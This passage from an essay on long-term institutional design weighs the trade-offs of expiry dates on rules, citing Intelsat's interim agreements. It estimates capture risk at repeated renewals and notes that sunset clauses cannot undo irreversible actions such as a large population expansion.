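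Forethought's successful example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A time limit could similarly help the two sides on population accept a voting rule that neither would accept for a thousand years.

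Shorter terms let people replace bad rules sooner, but they also give groups more chances to take control of the renewal process. If the planner's rules have 20-year terms, they will come up for renewal about 50 times in a thousand years. If each renewal carries a 1% chance that some group takes control, the chance that this happens at least once is almost 40%. With terms of a century, it falls to about 10%, but people may have to live with a bad rule for five times as long. A group that did take control might also abolish the expiry date, unless the designer had made the date permanent.

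She also has to decide what happens when a rule lapses. Letting a permission to expand expire favours the small plan, while letting a ban on expansion expire favours the large one.

An expiry date works only for commitments that people can still undo. If the assembly authorises the large plan for 20 years and the planner carries it out in 10, the permission will lapse on schedule, but the forty billion newcomers will still exist. An expiry date on the voting rule therefore needs a separate limit on what the planner may do before the first renewal, and a strict limit would keep the small plan in place at least until then.
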